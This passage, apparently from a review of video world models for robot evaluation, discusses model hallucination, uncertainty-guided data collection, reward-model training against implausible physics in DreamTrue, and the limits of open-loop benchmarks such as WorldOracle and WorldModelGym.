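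They then collected 50 new recordings for each task, using an agent that sought out the situations the model was worst at predicting. The agent used model-predictive control to maximise the round-trip error, looking 32 steps ahead and replanning after 16. After further training on these recordings, the model's rollouts on the new tasks were 3.0 decibels better than repeating the last frame.

| Recordings used for further training | Score when planning with the model on new tasks |
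|---|---|
| None | 0.28 |
| The agent takes no actions | 0.16 |
| Random actions | 0.23 |
| Actions with high predicted hallucination | 0.33 |
| An expert policy, or people playing | 0.36 |
| All of these together | 0.39 |

The signal-guided recordings scored close to those from experts and people, though each score rests on only three episodes per task. The method would be risky outside a simulator, as would the bonus for uncertain states in the earlier driving experiment, because a robot whose model hallucinates about glass may have to break glass to improve the model.

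### Correcting imagined failures without new accidents

*DreamTrue* avoids this by creating new actions on a computer. It takes a recorded movement and shifts the gripper's final position, so that the gripper may now miss the object. It then calculates the joint movements needed to reach that position, and the model generates the resulting video.

No real video exists for the altered movement, but some errors are still obvious, such as a box rising even though the gripper missed it. People marked such defects in tens of thousands of videos from eight models, and the developers trained a reward model to predict their labels. They then used reinforcement learning to make the video model generate fewer defects.

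People who didn't know which model had made each video judged the results on 160 altered movements. The training reduced the share of videos with an implausible interaction from 48.1% to 6.3%, but GE-Sim 2.0 had a similar rate, 7.5%, without it.

The drop in the average error of predicted success rates mentioned earlier, from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, comes from comparing DreamTrue with Ctrl-World on 240 simulated episodes. Of the 144 episodes that actually failed, Ctrl-World's videos showed 26 as successes and DreamTrue's showed 12. DreamTrue's videos also correctly showed 85 of the 96 successes, so it didn't reduce false successes by showing every episode as a failure. But the two models differ in many ways, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from the training on altered actions.

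The reward model's only input is the video. It can penalise a video in which a box floats, but if a smooth glass might either slip or stay in the gripper, both outcomes look plausible and the reward model can't identify which would actually happen. This kind of training can therefore make a model's videos follow visible rules of physics without enabling it to predict correctly whether a particular accident will happen.

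### Whether hallucination is only a matter of data

The recovery after 50 recordings per task is good evidence that missing data causes many hallucinations. Hansen and Wang also mapped the errors in four tasks and found most of them at the edges of the area that the training data covered.

Other results suggest that the model's design also matters. *GigaWorld-1* compared several ways of feeding actions into the same video model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the accuracy of the arm's path was 0.16 both when the model received no actions and when it received them through a mechanism normally used for text. Accuracy rose to 0.35 when the model received the planned movement as an image aligned with the camera view. With the text mechanism, the model had examples of actions and their results but made little use of the actions.

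The same study reports that adding general videos of physical events to robot recordings raised the average score from 0.57 to 0.61. But the gain came from a measure of stable textures, which the study had found to be misleading. The average of the other six measures fell slightly, from 0.619 to 0.612, so this result doesn't show that more varied data helps, though it may.

The coverage claim is also hard to refute, because one can attribute almost any error to the model having too little data for that situation. How much data is enough depends on the model, because one that makes good use of the actions may learn from 50 missed grasps what another doesn't learn from 5,000.

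If the claim is even partly right, a video model will tend to be least reliable in the rare situations that safety testers look for. The warning signals help only if testers treat the situation in a flagged video as still untested. If they discard flagged videos, they may discard most of the dangerous situations and conclude that the robot is safe.

The signals can also miss errors. In the earlier experiment with a slippery patch of road, networks trained without data from the patch made similar predictions that were all wrong. Inter-seed variance could fail in the same way, since a model can make the same mistake with every random seed.

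### What replayed actions can't reveal

The WorldOracle tests are open-loop, so they can't show how a policy would react to an error in the video. Suppose the real robot misses a piece of fruit, goes back and tries again, but the video wrongly shows the first grasp succeeding. The replayed arm still goes back, whereas a policy watching the video would carry the fruit to the basket.

Duan and colleagues include 60 recordings of a policy controlling the robot, but the policy chose those actions based on real images. The recordings therefore test only whether a video model can handle the hesitation and jitter of a policy's movements.

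In Reka's *WorldModelGym*, the policy acts on the model's prediction of the next observation while the real environment runs alongside. From time to time the model receives the real observation, and the benchmark records how much closer this brings its predictions to reality. The benchmark uses the same trained policy for every model, because a random policy would earn the same return whatever it saw, so the test could not measure the model's quality.
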